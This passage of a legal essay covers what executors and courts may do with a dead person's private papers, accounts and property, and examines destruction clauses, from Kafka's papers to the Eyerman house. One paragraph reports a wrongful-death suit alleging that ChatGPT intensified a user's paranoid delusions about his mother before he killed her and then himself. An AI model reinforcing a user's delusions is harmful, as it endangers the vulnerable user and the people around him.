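Smolensky traces the rule that privacy claims end at death to an old maxim that personal claims die with the person. Such claims exist largely to compensate people for distress, and the dead cannot be compensated. Any damages would go to the heirs, who may themselves have published the dead person's diary. Judges can accept this practical reason without deciding whether the dead can be harmed. The rule does little to reassure a diarist who worries while alive about what relatives will read later.

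American law makes several exceptions, and two of the best known arose from the same death. In July 1993 Vincent Foster, the deputy White House counsel, expected investigations into the firing of White House travel staff and met with the lawyer James Hamilton, who took three pages of notes. Foster killed himself nine days later. When a grand jury demanded the notes, an appeals court held that judges should weigh the notes' importance to a criminal case against the dead client's interest in secrecy.

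In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a balancing test by six votes to three and held that lawyer-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer out of evidence, survives the client's death. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that people speak more frankly to a lawyer if they know their words will stay secret after they die, because they may fear for their reputation or family. A balancing test would not reassure them, since clients cannot know in advance what a court will later find important. Courts do allow disclosure when heirs dispute a will, on the theory that the client would have wanted the lawyer to explain the will.

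Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. She pointed out that prosecutors can give a living client immunity and compel him to testify, but a dead client's knowledge may be lost for good. She was most troubled by cases in which a dead client had confessed to a crime and someone else was on trial for it. In her view, the innocent defendant's claim should prevail.

Rehnquist's argument about frankness applies to diarists too, but the privilege covers conversations with a lawyer, not private diaries. Prosecutors could demand a dead person's diary from the executor, so a secret written there has less legal protection than one told to a lawyer.

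The other case concerned photographs of Foster's body. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted that Foster had killed himself, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the government's decision to withhold them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004), the Court relied on the family's own interest in peace of mind, not on any interest of Foster's. The department therefore told agencies to be reasonably certain that a survivor exists before withholding records on this ground. The rule does not protect someone who outlives their whole family. It also gives a diarist little protection, because the case concerned government records and images of a death.

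According to *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), federal privacy rules protect a patient's health records for fifty years after death. The period is a compromise between the privacy of surviving relatives and the needs of historians and biographers. A hospital may give relatives who were involved in the patient's care the information relevant to their role, unless it knows that the patient had objected. The executor has wider rights and can see the records and authorise others to see them, so a man who names his sister as executor gives her access to any diagnosis in them that he wanted to hide from her.

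Copyright fills part of the gap, since it lasts for seventy years after an author's death in the United States. *IP, R.I.P* (Gilden, 2017) studied court papers and public statements by artists' heirs and found that they often sued to protect their family's privacy or the dead person's dignity, although legal scholars had mostly portrayed them as greedy or capricious. But the heirs decide whether to enforce the copyright, so it protects an author's privacy only as long as they share the author's wishes.

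### France and Germany

The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to the dead, but member states may make their own rules. *Post-mortem data*, published by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, describes France's 2016 rules, which let anyone in France leave directives on whether companies should keep, delete or pass on their data after they die.

French legislators also had to decide what should happen when someone leaves no directives. An early version of the bill would have automatically transferred the dead person's data rights to the heirs. CNIL objected that every heir could then see everything the person had put online, according to the notes to one amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Another amendment replaced the automatic transfer with access to the information needed to settle the estate. Under that amendment, an heir could trace a savings account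 but would have no general right to read love letters. The default matters a great deal because few people know they can leave directives (CNIL 2025).

On July 12, 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied inheritance law and ruled that a dead fifteen-year-old girl's contract with Facebook had passed to her parents as her heirs, entitling them to full access to her account. Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page, so her parents could not log in even though they had her password. They hoped to learn whether she had killed herself. According to DW's *German court says parents can inherit Facebook data* (2018), the presiding judge saw no reason to treat digital content differently from books and letters. The court also found that neither the girl's surviving personality rights nor the secrecy of telecommunications prevented access. Her parents had taken her place in the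 conversations, so they were not outsiders.

A commentary from the Berlin research institute HIIG questions this reasoning, because Facebook owed the girl a personalised service that it arguably could not provide to anyone else. The comparison with letters is also imperfect, because a box of letters holds mostly what other people wrote to the dead person, while an account holds both sides of every conversation. The girl's friends presumably expected only her to read their messages. People who post letters also risk having someone else read them, but they rarely leave behind a complete record of a friendship.

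Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick containing a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court held that this was not enough. Henrich (2020) reports that the court required Facebook to let the parents move around the account as their daughter had, though they could not actively use it.

If a person leaves no instructions, German heirs can generally read everything, while French heirs have a much narrower right of access. The German rule helps parents who want an explanation for a child's death, but it leaves users to protect their own private messages, and few fifteen-year-olds plan for their death. The French rule protects users who never made such plans, but it may leave parents without an explanation.

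### The order of priority in American law

Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model statute on access to a dead or incapacitated person's electronic records. It governs companies that hold such records under terms of service, and leaves out an employer's internal email. Whether a company must let an executor see an account depends on these steps:

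1. **The service's own tool.** Some companies provide a setting, separate from the terms of service, in which users say who may see their data after they die. If the user can change this choice at any time, it overrides a contrary instruction in a will.
2. **The will or another record.** If the company has no such tool or the user never used it, an instruction in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record applies.
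3. **The terms of service.** These apply if the user left no instruction. They prevail over an instruction only if the user agreed to the relevant term separately, and not just by accepting the terms as a whole.
4. **The statute's default.** If the terms do not deal with the matter, the executor can get a list of the people the user corresponded with, with dates and addresses, and most other files. The company must not hand over the content of messages unless the user consented or a court orders it.

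The words "other record" cover anything written on paper or stored electronically, and the act does not require a signature or witnesses. A note in a desk that reads "Nobody is to open my email" can therefore have legal force, even though the same note could not leave anyone property. But the email company will not know about the note unless someone produces it. An executor who wants to see the account has little reason to mention the note, so the instruction depends on the executor's honesty.

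Suppose Ruth uses her email provider's tool to request deletion upon her death. Five years later she makes a will that leaves everything to her nephew Daniel and names him executor. Her online choice prevails, although the will is more recent. The act defines a tool as a way to allow or refuse disclosure, so this result depends on a court treating a choice of deletion as a refusal. That seems the natural reading, and the drafters' introduction describes the section as covering deletion.

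The drafters gave the tool priority because a choice made there is "the clearest possible indication" of what the user wants for that account. This is convincing in Ruth's case, since a gift of everything she owns hardly shows that she had changed her mind about her email. It would be less convincing if the will said, "Daniel is to read my emails and keep the ones about our family." Her setting in the tool would then override her latest and most specific wish. She could have changed the setting at any time, but people often forget such settings.

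If Ruth had never used the tool, and the terms of service did not address the matter, Daniel would get the list of correspondents but not the messages, because inheriting everything would not give him permission to read them. He would need a court order, for instance on the ground that he could not settle the estate without them.

Ruth's choice applies to only one company, and it does not delete copies on her laptop or in her friends' inboxes. It also does not change who inherits her money. If her emails held the only record of a savings account, Daniel would still inherit the savings, but he might never find them.

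### Chatbot conversations

People tell chatbots private things, and the 2015 act does not make clear how to classify the logs. An essay on veda.ng treats them as the content of messages, so an executor would need the user's consent or a court order. But the drafters described electronic communications as passing between private parties, and a chatbot user exchanges text with the company's software, so the logs may not qualify. If they are stored files instead, the executor can get them unless the user said otherwise. The essay adds that ChatGPT users have no tool for giving instructions about their logs after death. Someone who wants to keep these conversations private can delete them or leave a written instruction that names the service.

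In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). The estate also alleges that OpenAI refuses to give it his full chat logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

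The digital assets act would not help Adams's executor, because the account belonged to her son, Soelberg. Her estate has to seek the logs as evidence in the lawsuit. Soelberg's executor could request them under the act if the state's version applied. Soelberg may well have wanted the logs kept private, but the estate of the woman he killed has a much stronger reason to read them than a curious relative would. A judge could allow disclosure but limit it to conversations that bear on her death.

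### Digital likenesses

The law has done more to protect a dead person's face and voice than their secrets, mainly because a famous likeness is worth money. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that the Dracula actor Bela Lugosi's right to exploit his name and likeness ended when he died. Legislators later created rights that heirs can inherit. Gilden lists terms of fifty years after death in Texas, seventy in California and a hundred in Indiana.

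New York strengthened its law on December 11, 2025, with immediate effect. According to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*, creators now need the heirs' consent before they use a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, sound recording or live musical performance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that the legislature also broadened the definition of a replica, which had covered only newly created, original performances. The law makes exceptions for documentaries, biographical works, news and political campaigns. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that media companies are liable for publishing an unauthorised replica only if they actually knew about the violation, and warns that the federal government may challenge the law.

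The heirs give this consent, so the law may not help an actor who hated the idea of a digital double but whose children want the fee. He would have to bind them another way, such as by leaving the rights to a trustee with instructions to refuse. The law also doesn't cover what a family might do in private, such as giving a dead father's letters to a company that builds a chatbot to imitate him. CNIL, the French regulator, calls such systems "deadbots". Its *Our Data After Us* makes nonbinding recommendations to inform people about the risks of deadbots and give them more control over how AI systems use their data.

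The American act, written in 2015, forbids executors to use their authority over an account to impersonate the user. Chatbots that write in a dead person's name were not yet common, but an executor who built one from a man's emails, obtained under the act, would struggle to argue that this was not impersonation.

### What an executor may read, keep, disclose and delete

American privacy law does not stop an executor from reading a diary found in the house. The digital assets act lets executors open files on a computer that belongs to the estate, and protects them from charges of unauthorised access. It does not protect a friend who merely knows the password. For online messages, the executor has to follow the act's order of priority.

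An executor who is allowed to read everything still needs a reason to do so. One who was told to burn papers unread may have to look for a will, unpaid bills or a tax return, but can stop reading a notebook once it is clearly a diary. The act makes this restraint harder than it should be for online accounts. If an executor asks only for emails about money, the company may refuse on the ground that sorting them is an undue burden. Either side can then go to court, where a judge may order the release of all the messages, only those from certain dates, or none, or may review them in private. An executor who wants to respect the dead person's privacy should therefore ask for messages from a range of dates.

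Privacy law rarely forces an executor to keep or destroy a diary. An executor who keeps it for the time being should leave it closed and tell the heirs who will own it what the author asked, so that they can consider the request, though they may ignore it.

Disclosure carries more legal risk. Executors have a duty of confidentiality, and the act's drafters note that existing law forbids executors to disclose what they learn in their work. An executor who finds evidence of an affair in the emails while looking for a bank statement should not tell the family. Publishing a letter requires the copyright owner's permission, and living people whose secrets appear in it may sue. A court can still demand papers as evidence, and the executor must then hand them over or argue that a privilege applies.

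Executors may ask a company to close the dead person's account if this is not fraudulent and does not breach their duties to the estate. Daniel should not close an account that holds evidence of a debt, a tax liability or a claim that someone is about to bring. Once he has dealt with these, he can close it without having opened any personal messages.

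## Instructions to destroy valuable property

Privacy law rarely stops an executor from destroying what the dead person wanted destroyed, but judges are more likely to intervene when the property is worth money. American courts have usually refused to let executors carry out instructions to destroy valuable property, though for different reasons.

### The house on Kingsbury Place

Louise Woodruff Johnston owned a handsome house on Kingsbury Place, a private street in St. Louis. She died in January 1973, and her will told her executor to raze the house, sell the land and add the money to the rest of her estate. The people who stood to inherit did not object, but her neighbours and the street's trustees sued to stop the demolition. They lost at trial, but in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975), the Missouri Court of Appeals ruled for them, two to one.

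The majority calculated that demolishing the house would lose the estate at least $39,350. The house and land were worth $40,000, while the empty lot would sell for no more than $5,000 and the demolition would cost $4,350, leaving the estate at most $650. Adjoining properties would lose an estimated $10,000 in value, and a witness compared the resulting gap in the street to a missing front tooth. The majority also noted that St. Louis had lost more than 14 percent of its housing units in the 1960s.

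The majority found no benefit to offset these losses. Johnston's will gave no reason for the instruction, so they thought the demolition would serve only "the caprice of the dead testatrix". They accepted that living owners have more freedom to be wasteful, because the wish to enjoy or save their money normally restrains them, while an executor with no stake in the house has no such restraint. They quoted an example from the Restatement of Trusts, in which someone leaves $1,000 to a trustee with orders to throw it into the sea. The trustee must keep the money for the estate, and must repay it if he obeys.

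Judge Clemens dissented, accusing his colleagues of claiming "a psychic knowledge" of Johnston's reasons when the record did not mention any. He pointed out that neither the city nor her beneficiaries had sued, and that the street already had a vacant lot, which the trustees maintained well. The city made the street a landmark only after Johnston died, at the request of residents who apparently expected the demolition. Clemens thought that judges should look for public policy in constitutions, statutes and earlier decisions instead of inventing it. Johnston could have razed the house herself, and he saw nothing that prevented her from ordering her executor to do it.

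Clemens was right that Johnston may have had a reason she kept to herself. Razing the house would harm the neighbours whatever her reason was, but it would have harmed them just as much if she had done it a year before she died. The majority's decision therefore depends on the idea that people decide less carefully what happens to their property after they die than what happens to it while they are alive.

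### Other houses and a coffin full of diamonds

Robert Pace of Cayuga County, New York, left two houses worth about $50,000 in trust. He told the trustee, a bank, to raze everything except a garage and a tool shed, and to keep the land vacant until his nephew, his nephew's wife and all their children had died. In *Will of Pace* (1977), Judge Saperstein followed the Missouri decision and refused. The family would have paid inheritance tax on two sound houses, the cost of demolishing them, and property tax on an empty lot for perhaps eighty years. He compared the instruction to ordering the bank to destroy $50,000 in negotiable instruments. He called Pace's wishes capricious, although it appeared to him that Pace wanted the vacant land as a memorial, which is a reason to demolish the houses, if perhaps a poor one.

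In *National City Bank v. Case Western Reserve University* (Ohio, 1976), the court heard evidence that the owner wanted her house razed so that nobody could turn it into a rooming house or a business, as had happened to many nearby homes. Strahilevitz reports that the court held her instruction compatible with public policy but still directed the sale of the house to the local historical society. He lists the case among those in which judges worried that the owner might have changed her mind if she had known certain facts. A historical society was unlikely to turn the house into a rooming house, so the sale arguably served her purpose without the demolition.

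A New Hampshire man left land to a forest protection society on condition that his executor dismantle all the buildings, except possibly the original house. In 1978 the state's supreme court decided that the executor could sell all the buildings instead, and called this a "constructive dismantling". The court presented its refusal to follow the instruction as an interpretation of it, as Brod did in some of his arguments.

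A court did allow Anna Beck's executor to demolish her house in Buffalo, New York. Her grandfather had built it, and when the city's urban renewal agency tried to demolish it in 1973, she and her sister resisted. After long negotiations, the house was moved to another site, and Beck agreed in writing to have it demolished after her death, when the city could buy the lot. She died in 1998 and her will ordered the demolition, but the agency now wanted to keep the house. Mattina (1998), in *In re the Estate of Anna M. Beck*, ruled for the executor. He noted that the house was not a landmark and that its upkeep might burden the parish church that inherited the rest of her estate. He also questioned whether Beck was the one being capricious. As of 2004, this was the only reported case in which an American court had ordered a house razed because a will required it (Strahilevitz 2004).

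Sykas (2001), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, argues that public policy is a weak basis for these decisions because it depends on subjective ideas about property. The cases are hard to reconcile, but Beck differed from Johnston in two ways that probably helped her. She had explained her plan in signed agreements, and the church that would inherit wanted the executor to carry it out. An owner who wants an instruction obeyed would do well to write down the reason for it.

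*Administrability over Testamentary Freedom of Disposition* (Bennardo, 2025) argues more generally that the real priority of American inheritance law is to make estates easy to administer, and that courts override a testator's wishes when following them would cause too much trouble. This would help explain the hostility to Pace's plan, which required a bank to look after an empty lot for decades. It would not explain a refusal to burn a box of papers, since burning them is easier than finding a buyer.

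Eva Meksras told her executor to bury her with her diamonds and other jewellery. In 1974 a Pennsylvania court refused to allow this, out of concern about grave robbery rather than waste. The judge feared that thieves would read wills, which are public records, to choose which graves to rob. Strahilevitz finds this unconvincing, since Americans often bury people in their wedding rings. A careful testator could also avoid attracting thieves by asking to be buried with the contents of a particular drawer.

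Drennan reports in *Buried with Property* that *Meksras* is still the only published case of its kind, and that no published decision settles what an executor should do even with a clearly reasonable request, such as burial in a cheap ring. The request might require the executor to bury the ring, only permit it, or give the executor no protection if a beneficiary complains. Drennan proposes that judges consider the dead person's motives and the harm to beneficiaries and the public. Until judges adopt such a test, an executor who obeys a destruction clause without asking anyone is taking a risk, as the trustee at the seaside would be.

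### What the owner gives up

Jesse Dukeminier and Stanley Johanson gave the best-known argument against obeying these clauses in the 1984 edition of their textbook *Wills, Trusts, and Estates*, which Strahilevitz quotes at length. They argued that having to live without the property discourages people from destroying it foolishly during their lives, but not from ordering its destruction after they die. They concluded that courts should ordinarily require a convincing justification before allowing the destruction.

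Other scholars have added social reasons. Adam Hirsch says that the dead do not have to face the people they have hurt. Richard Posner, a federal judge, notes that neighbours and relatives can try to change a living owner's mind. Strahilevitz replies that living owners can destroy small things in secret, and that Johnston would have had to move away from her neighbours if she had razed her house while alive. He adds that a hearing after the owner's death tends to be one-sided, because nobody can explain what the owner was thinking.

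His main reply is that the owner does give something up while alive. Suppose Helen is seventy, has a house worth $400,000 and expects to live another fifteen years. She could sell the house today but keep the right to live in it until she dies. This is called selling a future interest. The buyer will pay less than the full value because they have to wait fifteen years for the house. If money grows at 5 percent a year, and we ignore the value of the land and any change in house prices, a fair price is $400,000 ÷ 1.05¹⁵, or about $192,000. If Helen instead keeps the house and orders its demolition, she gives up $192,000 that she could have spent on travel or a nurse.

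She gives up more as she gets older. At eighty-five, with five years to live, she could sell the future interest for about $313,000. Strahilevitz concludes that an elderly owner who orders destruction in a will gives up most of what an owner who destroys property while alive does, so the two differ only in degree.

Strahilevitz concedes that this works less well for the very rich, who may not notice the missing money, and works badly for the dying. In her last week Helen could sell the house for nearly its full value, but she would have almost no time to enjoy the money. She can also change her will at any time before then. He compares making such a will to lighting a fuse of unknown length, since she might die or lose the capacity to change it sooner than she expects.

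A more serious problem is that most people never consider selling a future interest. Lenders offer something similar in a reverse mortgage, which pays an elderly homeowner now and is repaid when the house is sold, but they made only about 32,000 of these loans between 1989 and 1999. A neighbour who leaves her house to her niece gives up the same $192,000 as Helen. Helen's failure to sell is therefore poor evidence that she thought carefully about the demolition, or even that she knew she had a choice.

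Strahilevitz proposes a "safe harbour" to deal with this. A court would honour a destruction clause if the owner had publicly offered the future interest for sale while alive and turned down the best offer. Helen would set a secret minimum price. If somebody bid more, she would get the money and the house would survive her. If nobody did, her executor could demolish it, unless the government bought it compulsorily. Schuler (2004) reports in *Right to destroy property, or lack of it, has implications* that the advertisement would have the added advantage of alerting her relatives and neighbours while they could still talk her out of it.

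The safe harbour would show that Helen meant what she wrote, but not that demolition was a good idea. Strahilevitz accepts that a thousand people who each value a building a little might fail to organise a bid. The scheme works even less well for manuscripts. He would let writers advertise their name and a broad description without showing anyone the text, but a diarist would still have to reveal that the diary existed. Kafka would have passed the test easily, because hardly anyone in 1922 would have bid for his drafts, so he would have given up almost nothing by refusing.

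### Brod before an American court

Strahilevitz also imagines an American author, K, whose will plainly orders Brod to burn his unpublished work. This is a stronger instruction than Kafka's, which was not in a will. Brod asks a court what to do, and argues that the papers have great literary and commercial value. Posner wrote that such cases are common and that courts would typically strike out the order for public policy reasons. Strahilevitz thinks the court should let the papers burn. He argues that this would encourage other authors to write freely, and that K is the best judge of what will help his reputation and estate. He also argues that burning the papers may be a statement in itself, and that saving them would force K to speak.

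Strahilevitz compares K to the clothing company Hugo Boss, which can refuse to sell substandard garments to protect its name. A weak book might likewise reduce the value of K's good ones. The heir of the painter Robert Henri destroyed 550 of his paintings to raise the value of the roughly 3,450 that remained. But protecting the value of other works is a poor argument for burning *The Trial*, which made Kafka's other work more valuable. If the aim is to maximize the estate's value, a judge could ask the heirs. K may care about his reputation for its own sake rather than for money, and that is a better reason to respect his choice.

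Burning one's work can be a statement. The photographer Brett Weston marked his eightieth birthday by burning all but twelve of his thousands of negatives, partly because he did not want other people to make prints from them. K might want to show the public that he would never tolerate inferior work. But a statement needs an audience. Pratchett's steamroller had one, but Kafka asked Brod to collect and burn his papers without announcing anything. This argument therefore does not support carrying out the instructions of an author who wants to disappear quietly.

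The argument about forced speech draws on the First Amendment, which prevents the American government from making people say things they do not want to say. Strahilevitz accepts that the dead presumably have no First Amendment rights, but thinks the principle still counts against making a dead author share private words. K might have been willing to publish his novel only if he were alive to defend it. Strahilevitz compares his case to disputes between divorced people over frozen embryos. Courts have usually sided with the one who does not want to become a parent, even when the other wants to give the embryos to a childless couple.

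The comparison with an unwilling parent is weak, because the parent has to live with the result and K does not. The argument also counts only against publication. In Strahilevitz's example the court orders Brod to publish, but a judge could forbid him to burn the papers without ordering him to publish them, and K would not be forced to speak if his novel stayed in a locked box.

### Whether authors would write less

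Strahilevitz argues that authors who cannot trust their executors will take fewer risks and burn their drafts early. He gives the example of the painter Georges Rouault, who threw 315 of his canvases into a furnace. Rouault's daughter explained that he was afraid he would never have time to finish them.

Suppose a novelist becomes seriously ill halfway through a book and does not want anyone to read it unfinished. If she trusts her executor to burn the draft after her death, she keeps it and finishes the book if she recovers. If she does not trust him, she burns the draft now. Readers then lose a book only if she would have recovered and finished it, or changed her mind about the draft. Otherwise, a trusted executor would have burned it anyway.

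The loss would be larger if distrust stopped people from starting books, because some of those books would have turned out well and been published in the author's lifetime. Nobody knows how often this happens. Strahilevitz admits that K might have written just as much without any power to have his papers destroyed. It is probably rare with novels, since most novelists start a book hoping to finish it, and one who worries about a bad draft can destroy it the same day. Kafka wrote *The Castle* in 1922, after Brod had told him that he would not burn his papers, although Kafka may not have believed him.

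The argument is more convincing for diaries, letters and working notes, where the writer fears that someone will read something honest. Strahilevitz makes a similar point about American presidents, who may avoid writing down sensitive ideas if the law forces them to preserve all their papers. A diarist who expects her executor to read everything can write a duller diary, and readers would then gain little from the executor's disobedience.

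This reasoning applies to more than writers. Anyone who makes a will depends on other people to carry it out, and benefits now from being confident that they will. Strahilevitz observes that people seem to get a lot of satisfaction from knowing that they will be buried in their wedding rings. So even an executor who agrees with Epicurus that nothing can harm the dead has a reason to obey them, because disobeying could make living people less confident that their own wishes will be carried out.

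Disobedience can weaken people's confidence that their own instructions will be followed, but this reason for obeying is stronger for a judge than for an executor. When a court strikes out a clause, lawyers tell their clients, and many people learn that they cannot rely on similar clauses. When an executor keeps a diary he was told to destroy, other people's confidence suffers only if they hear about it. Taken alone, this argument would even favour an executor who disobeys secretly over one who admits it, which is a good reason to also consider what the executor may owe the person who trusted him. An executor who disobeys openly can still limit the damage by giving a narrow reason. Few people would stop trusting executors because one of them saved a diary that cleared an innocent prisoner, but more would if he had saved it because it was interesting.

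### The public's claim on cultural works

For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, American legal dictionaries described an owner as someone who could do as he pleased with his property, "even to spoil or destroy it". *Black's Law Dictionary* dropped those words in 1999. That year, the law professor Joseph Sax published *Playing Darts with a Rembrandt*, which argues that the law gives owners too much freedom to destroy things that matter to everyone.

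As Strahilevitz summarises the book, Sax regards a collector with an important painting as its steward, who should preserve it and let scholars and the public see it. He would forbid owners to destroy works of art and literature, antiquities, correspondence with public officials, and architecturally important new buildings. He worries that later generations permanently lose these things without having had a say.

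A great novel fits this argument better than Johnston's house does, because any number of people can read a book, while a house can serve only a few at a time. It is much harder to decide which manuscripts to protect. The inventory of Kafka's estate listed his manuscripts as having no financial value, so a rule that protected only works of recognised importance would probably have missed them. A rule that protected anything that might become important would cover every diary and every abandoned first novel, and most of their authors would lose control of their papers without anything important being saved.

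Sax makes an exception for the people who created the work, because he thinks artists should control their own legacy. He and Strahilevitz disagree about most kinds of destruction, but both think a novelist may burn her own novel. Sax is less generous to public figures, and would strongly discourage Supreme Court justices from destroying their working papers.

The exception is less clear once the novelist has died. If she left an order to burn the book, her executor would be carrying out her decision, so the exception should arguably cover him too. If she left no order, her heirs would own a book they did not write, and under Sax's reasoning they would have to keep it. Strahilevitz would let them destroy it to protect her reputation, reasoning that they share her interest in the value of her work. The burning of Byron's memoirs shows the danger of this, because his executor also wanted to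 protect Byron's reputation. Under Sax's rule, Byron could have burned the memoirs himself, but John Murray, who had bought them, would have had to keep them.

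## When an executor may decide alone and when a court must

Executors may settle some questions themselves but are expected to take others to court, depending mainly on whether the will gives them a choice. In each of the American demolition cases, a judge ruled before anyone demolished the house. If Louise Johnston's executor had demolished her house or quietly kept it without a ruling, he would have been relying on his own answer to a question that divided the Missouri judges two to one.

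### Discretion and wording

In law, discretion is a power to choose that a will or trust gives to the person carrying it out, but it does not permit that person to ignore a duty. Suppose a man writes in his will that his executor "may destroy any of my letters that would hurt a living person". The executor can burn a letter about one friend's drinking and keep a letter about another's, and a judge will not overrule him just because she would have chosen differently. But he cannot burn a letter showing that he owed the dead man $5,000, because he would be using the power for himself. He also cannot burn all the letters without reading them, because his job is to choose which ones to destroy.

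Section 814 of the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000) requires even trustees with "absolute", "sole" or "uncontrolled" discretion to act in good faith, follow the trust's terms and purposes, and consider the beneficiaries' interests. Most American states have adopted this model statute in some form.

A will can also let an executor decide how to do something but not whether to do it. Ida Capers, who died in January 1963, directed her executors to have her dogs humanely destroyed. According to the Orphans' Court of Pennsylvania's *In re Capers' Estate* (1964), she gave them the "power and discretion necessary to carry out the same". That wording let them choose the vet and the day, but it did not let them spare the dogs.

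The same distinction should have mattered more in New Hampshire's "constructive dismantling" case. Elizabeth Jones's will left her farm to a forest protection society on condition that her executor dismantle and dispose of the buildings "as he, in his discretion, may deem best". A farm museum wanted the buildings and offered to maintain them. The executor thought sparing them would go against her instructions and refused, so the society asked the courts to decide.

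The Supreme Court of New Hampshire emphasized the word "discretion" in *In re Estate of Jones* (1978) and held that giving the land and buildings to the museum would not go against Jones's intent. It also held that her "condition" was not a true condition, partly because she had not said that the society would lose the land if the buildings were left standing.

The executor's reading was more natural. In the next sentence of the will, Jones gave him "sole discretion" to decide whether the original house should survive, so she knew how to leave such a decision to him. She also knew how to express a mere wish, since she left the society $5,000 and wrote that spending it on upkeep of the property was "my wish, but not my direction". An author who writes "burn my papers in whatever way my executor thinks best" may similarly give a court more freedom to save them than she intended.

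According to a newspaper report, *Lord Morley's Will*, the British politician and writer Viscount Morley left his letters and diaries to his nephew to deal with at the nephew's discretion. Morley told his executors to refuse to help any biographer get access to the papers. The nephew could presumably show a diary to a biographer once he owned it, but an executor who did so beforehand would have disobeyed Morley.

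Tennessee Williams stated in his will his "wish" that nobody alter his plays for major productions. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, thinks the lawyer who drafted this probably knew that nobody could enforce it. He points out that a loyal literary executor may honour such a request anyway, though the novelist Willa Cather's successors disregarded the limits she wanted on the use of her letters.

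A document can be binding even if it is called a wish. Forbes Solicitors' *Tulbut v Davey* describes a 2018 English case about a "letter of wishes", a document that normally only guides trustees. This one set out what the trustees could and could not do, and the court treated it as part of the will, partly because of its commanding tone.

### Declining, asking and agreeing

An executor who thinks an instruction is wrong can decline the role before starting work, as Adam Smith declined to publish Hume's *Dialogues*. Someone who has already accepted usually needs the court's permission to resign, and must hand over the papers intact. An executor who declines avoids taking part, but a replacement may still burn the papers.

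If the instruction is unclear, the executor can ask a court what it means. Capers's executors did this a month after she died, because they were unsure whether to take such a drastic step without a judge's authority. The judge said they were right to ask, and that obeying the clause would have been a course "from which there is no appeal".

It is less clear that a court must answer an executor who understands an instruction but thinks it unwise. According to McDermott's *Trustees Momentous Decisions in the US, England & Offshore*, American trustees have traditionally been entitled to a court's instructions only when there is reasonable doubt about their powers or duties. Other rules are broader. LawNews.TV's *Can Courts Bless a Trustee's Decision* notes that the drafters of the Uniform Trust Code meant courts to be available even without an actual dispute, and that California lets trustees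 ask for instructions about a trust's internal affairs. An executor can also ask the court to strike out the instruction as contrary to public policy.

The last route is to get the consent of everyone entitled to the property. New Hampshire, for example, lets executors sell land with the written consent of the spouse and those who inherit, unless the will says otherwise. The state's statute on sales of real estate allows a judge to appoint a guardian for heirs who cannot consent or cannot be found. Consent must also be informed. In Florida, according to Dean Mead's *Estate and Succession Planning*, it protects a trustee only if the trustee has fully disclosed the plan and the beneficiary knows their rights and agrees willingly.

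Under the traditional American rule, beneficiaries cannot end a trust early, even by unanimous agreement, if doing so would defeat one of the settlor's main purposes. In *Estate of Bonardi*, reprinted in CALI's *Modification and Termination of Trusts*, a New Jersey appeals court reversed a judgment that had allowed a trust created by a man's will to end early. Heirs who agree to keep a manuscript give up only their own right to complain.

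### Changing the terms of a trust

Equitable deviation is a court's power to change a trust's terms when unforeseen circumstances would defeat its purpose. In an 1874 New Hampshire case, *Methodist Episcopal Society v. Heirs of Harriman*, the judge explained the idea with a trust fund invested in stocks that have become doubtful. He asked whether the beneficiary must watch the property "melt away" because the will had left those particular stocks, and answered that a court could order their sale "to preserve and not to destroy the intention of the testator".

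Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code gives the modern version, which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts has enacted along with many other states. It allows two kinds of change:

1. If circumstances that the settlor did not anticipate have arisen, a court may change how the trust is run or who gets what, or end the trust, provided that this furthers the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the change must follow what the settlor would probably have wanted.
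2. If the existing terms for running the trust have become impracticable or wasteful, or get in the way of running it, a court may change those terms. This does not require unforeseen circumstances.

Suppose a novelist leaves her notebooks in trust and orders the trustee to keep them in the family house, which then starts to flood every spring. A court could let the trustee move them, because she wanted them kept safe. Now suppose she ordered the trustee to burn them after her sister's death, explaining that nobody would want them and that storing them would burden her family. If a library offers to take them for free, the trustee has a good argument that giving them to the library serves her purpose. But if she wanted them burned because she thought they were bad, their becoming unexpectedly famous would not help the trustee argue for keeping them.

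Courts have a similar power over charitable gifts, called cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under section 413 of the code, if a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, a court can redirect the property to a use that fits the donor's charitable purposes. If an author leaves her papers in trust for a college's students and the college closes, the court can send them to another college. Cy pres can change the charitable purpose itself, while deviation usually changes the means, but the two overlap. When a court lifts a restriction on a charity's investments, it is hard to see a practical difference between them, according to an article on JD Supra.

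Under section 66 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a trustee must ask a court to change an administrative term, meaning one about how the trust is run, if the trustee knows or should know that unforeseen circumstances justify the change and that keeping the term could seriously harm the trust or its beneficiaries. The trustee who was told to keep the notebooks in the flooding house therefore could not cite that instruction as a defense for their ruin. But the duty covers only administrative terms. An order to burn the notebooks determines whether anyone will receive them, so the trustee probably would not have to challenge it.

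These rules bind trustees, including trustees of trusts created by wills. They do not directly bind an executor who is only collecting the property, paying debts and handing over the rest. The Uniform Probate Code, a separate model statute that fewer states have adopted, treats executors more like trustees by holding them to the same standard of care and letting them take questions to court. Judges also borrow from trust law. In *Jacobs v. Bean* (1954), a case brought by executors, the Supreme Court of New Hampshire cited trust law for the rule that a will may require "the impractical" but not "the impossible". An executor can therefore ask a judge to follow the reasoning of section 412, but may not have the same right to a change as a trustee.

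### The dog Sido

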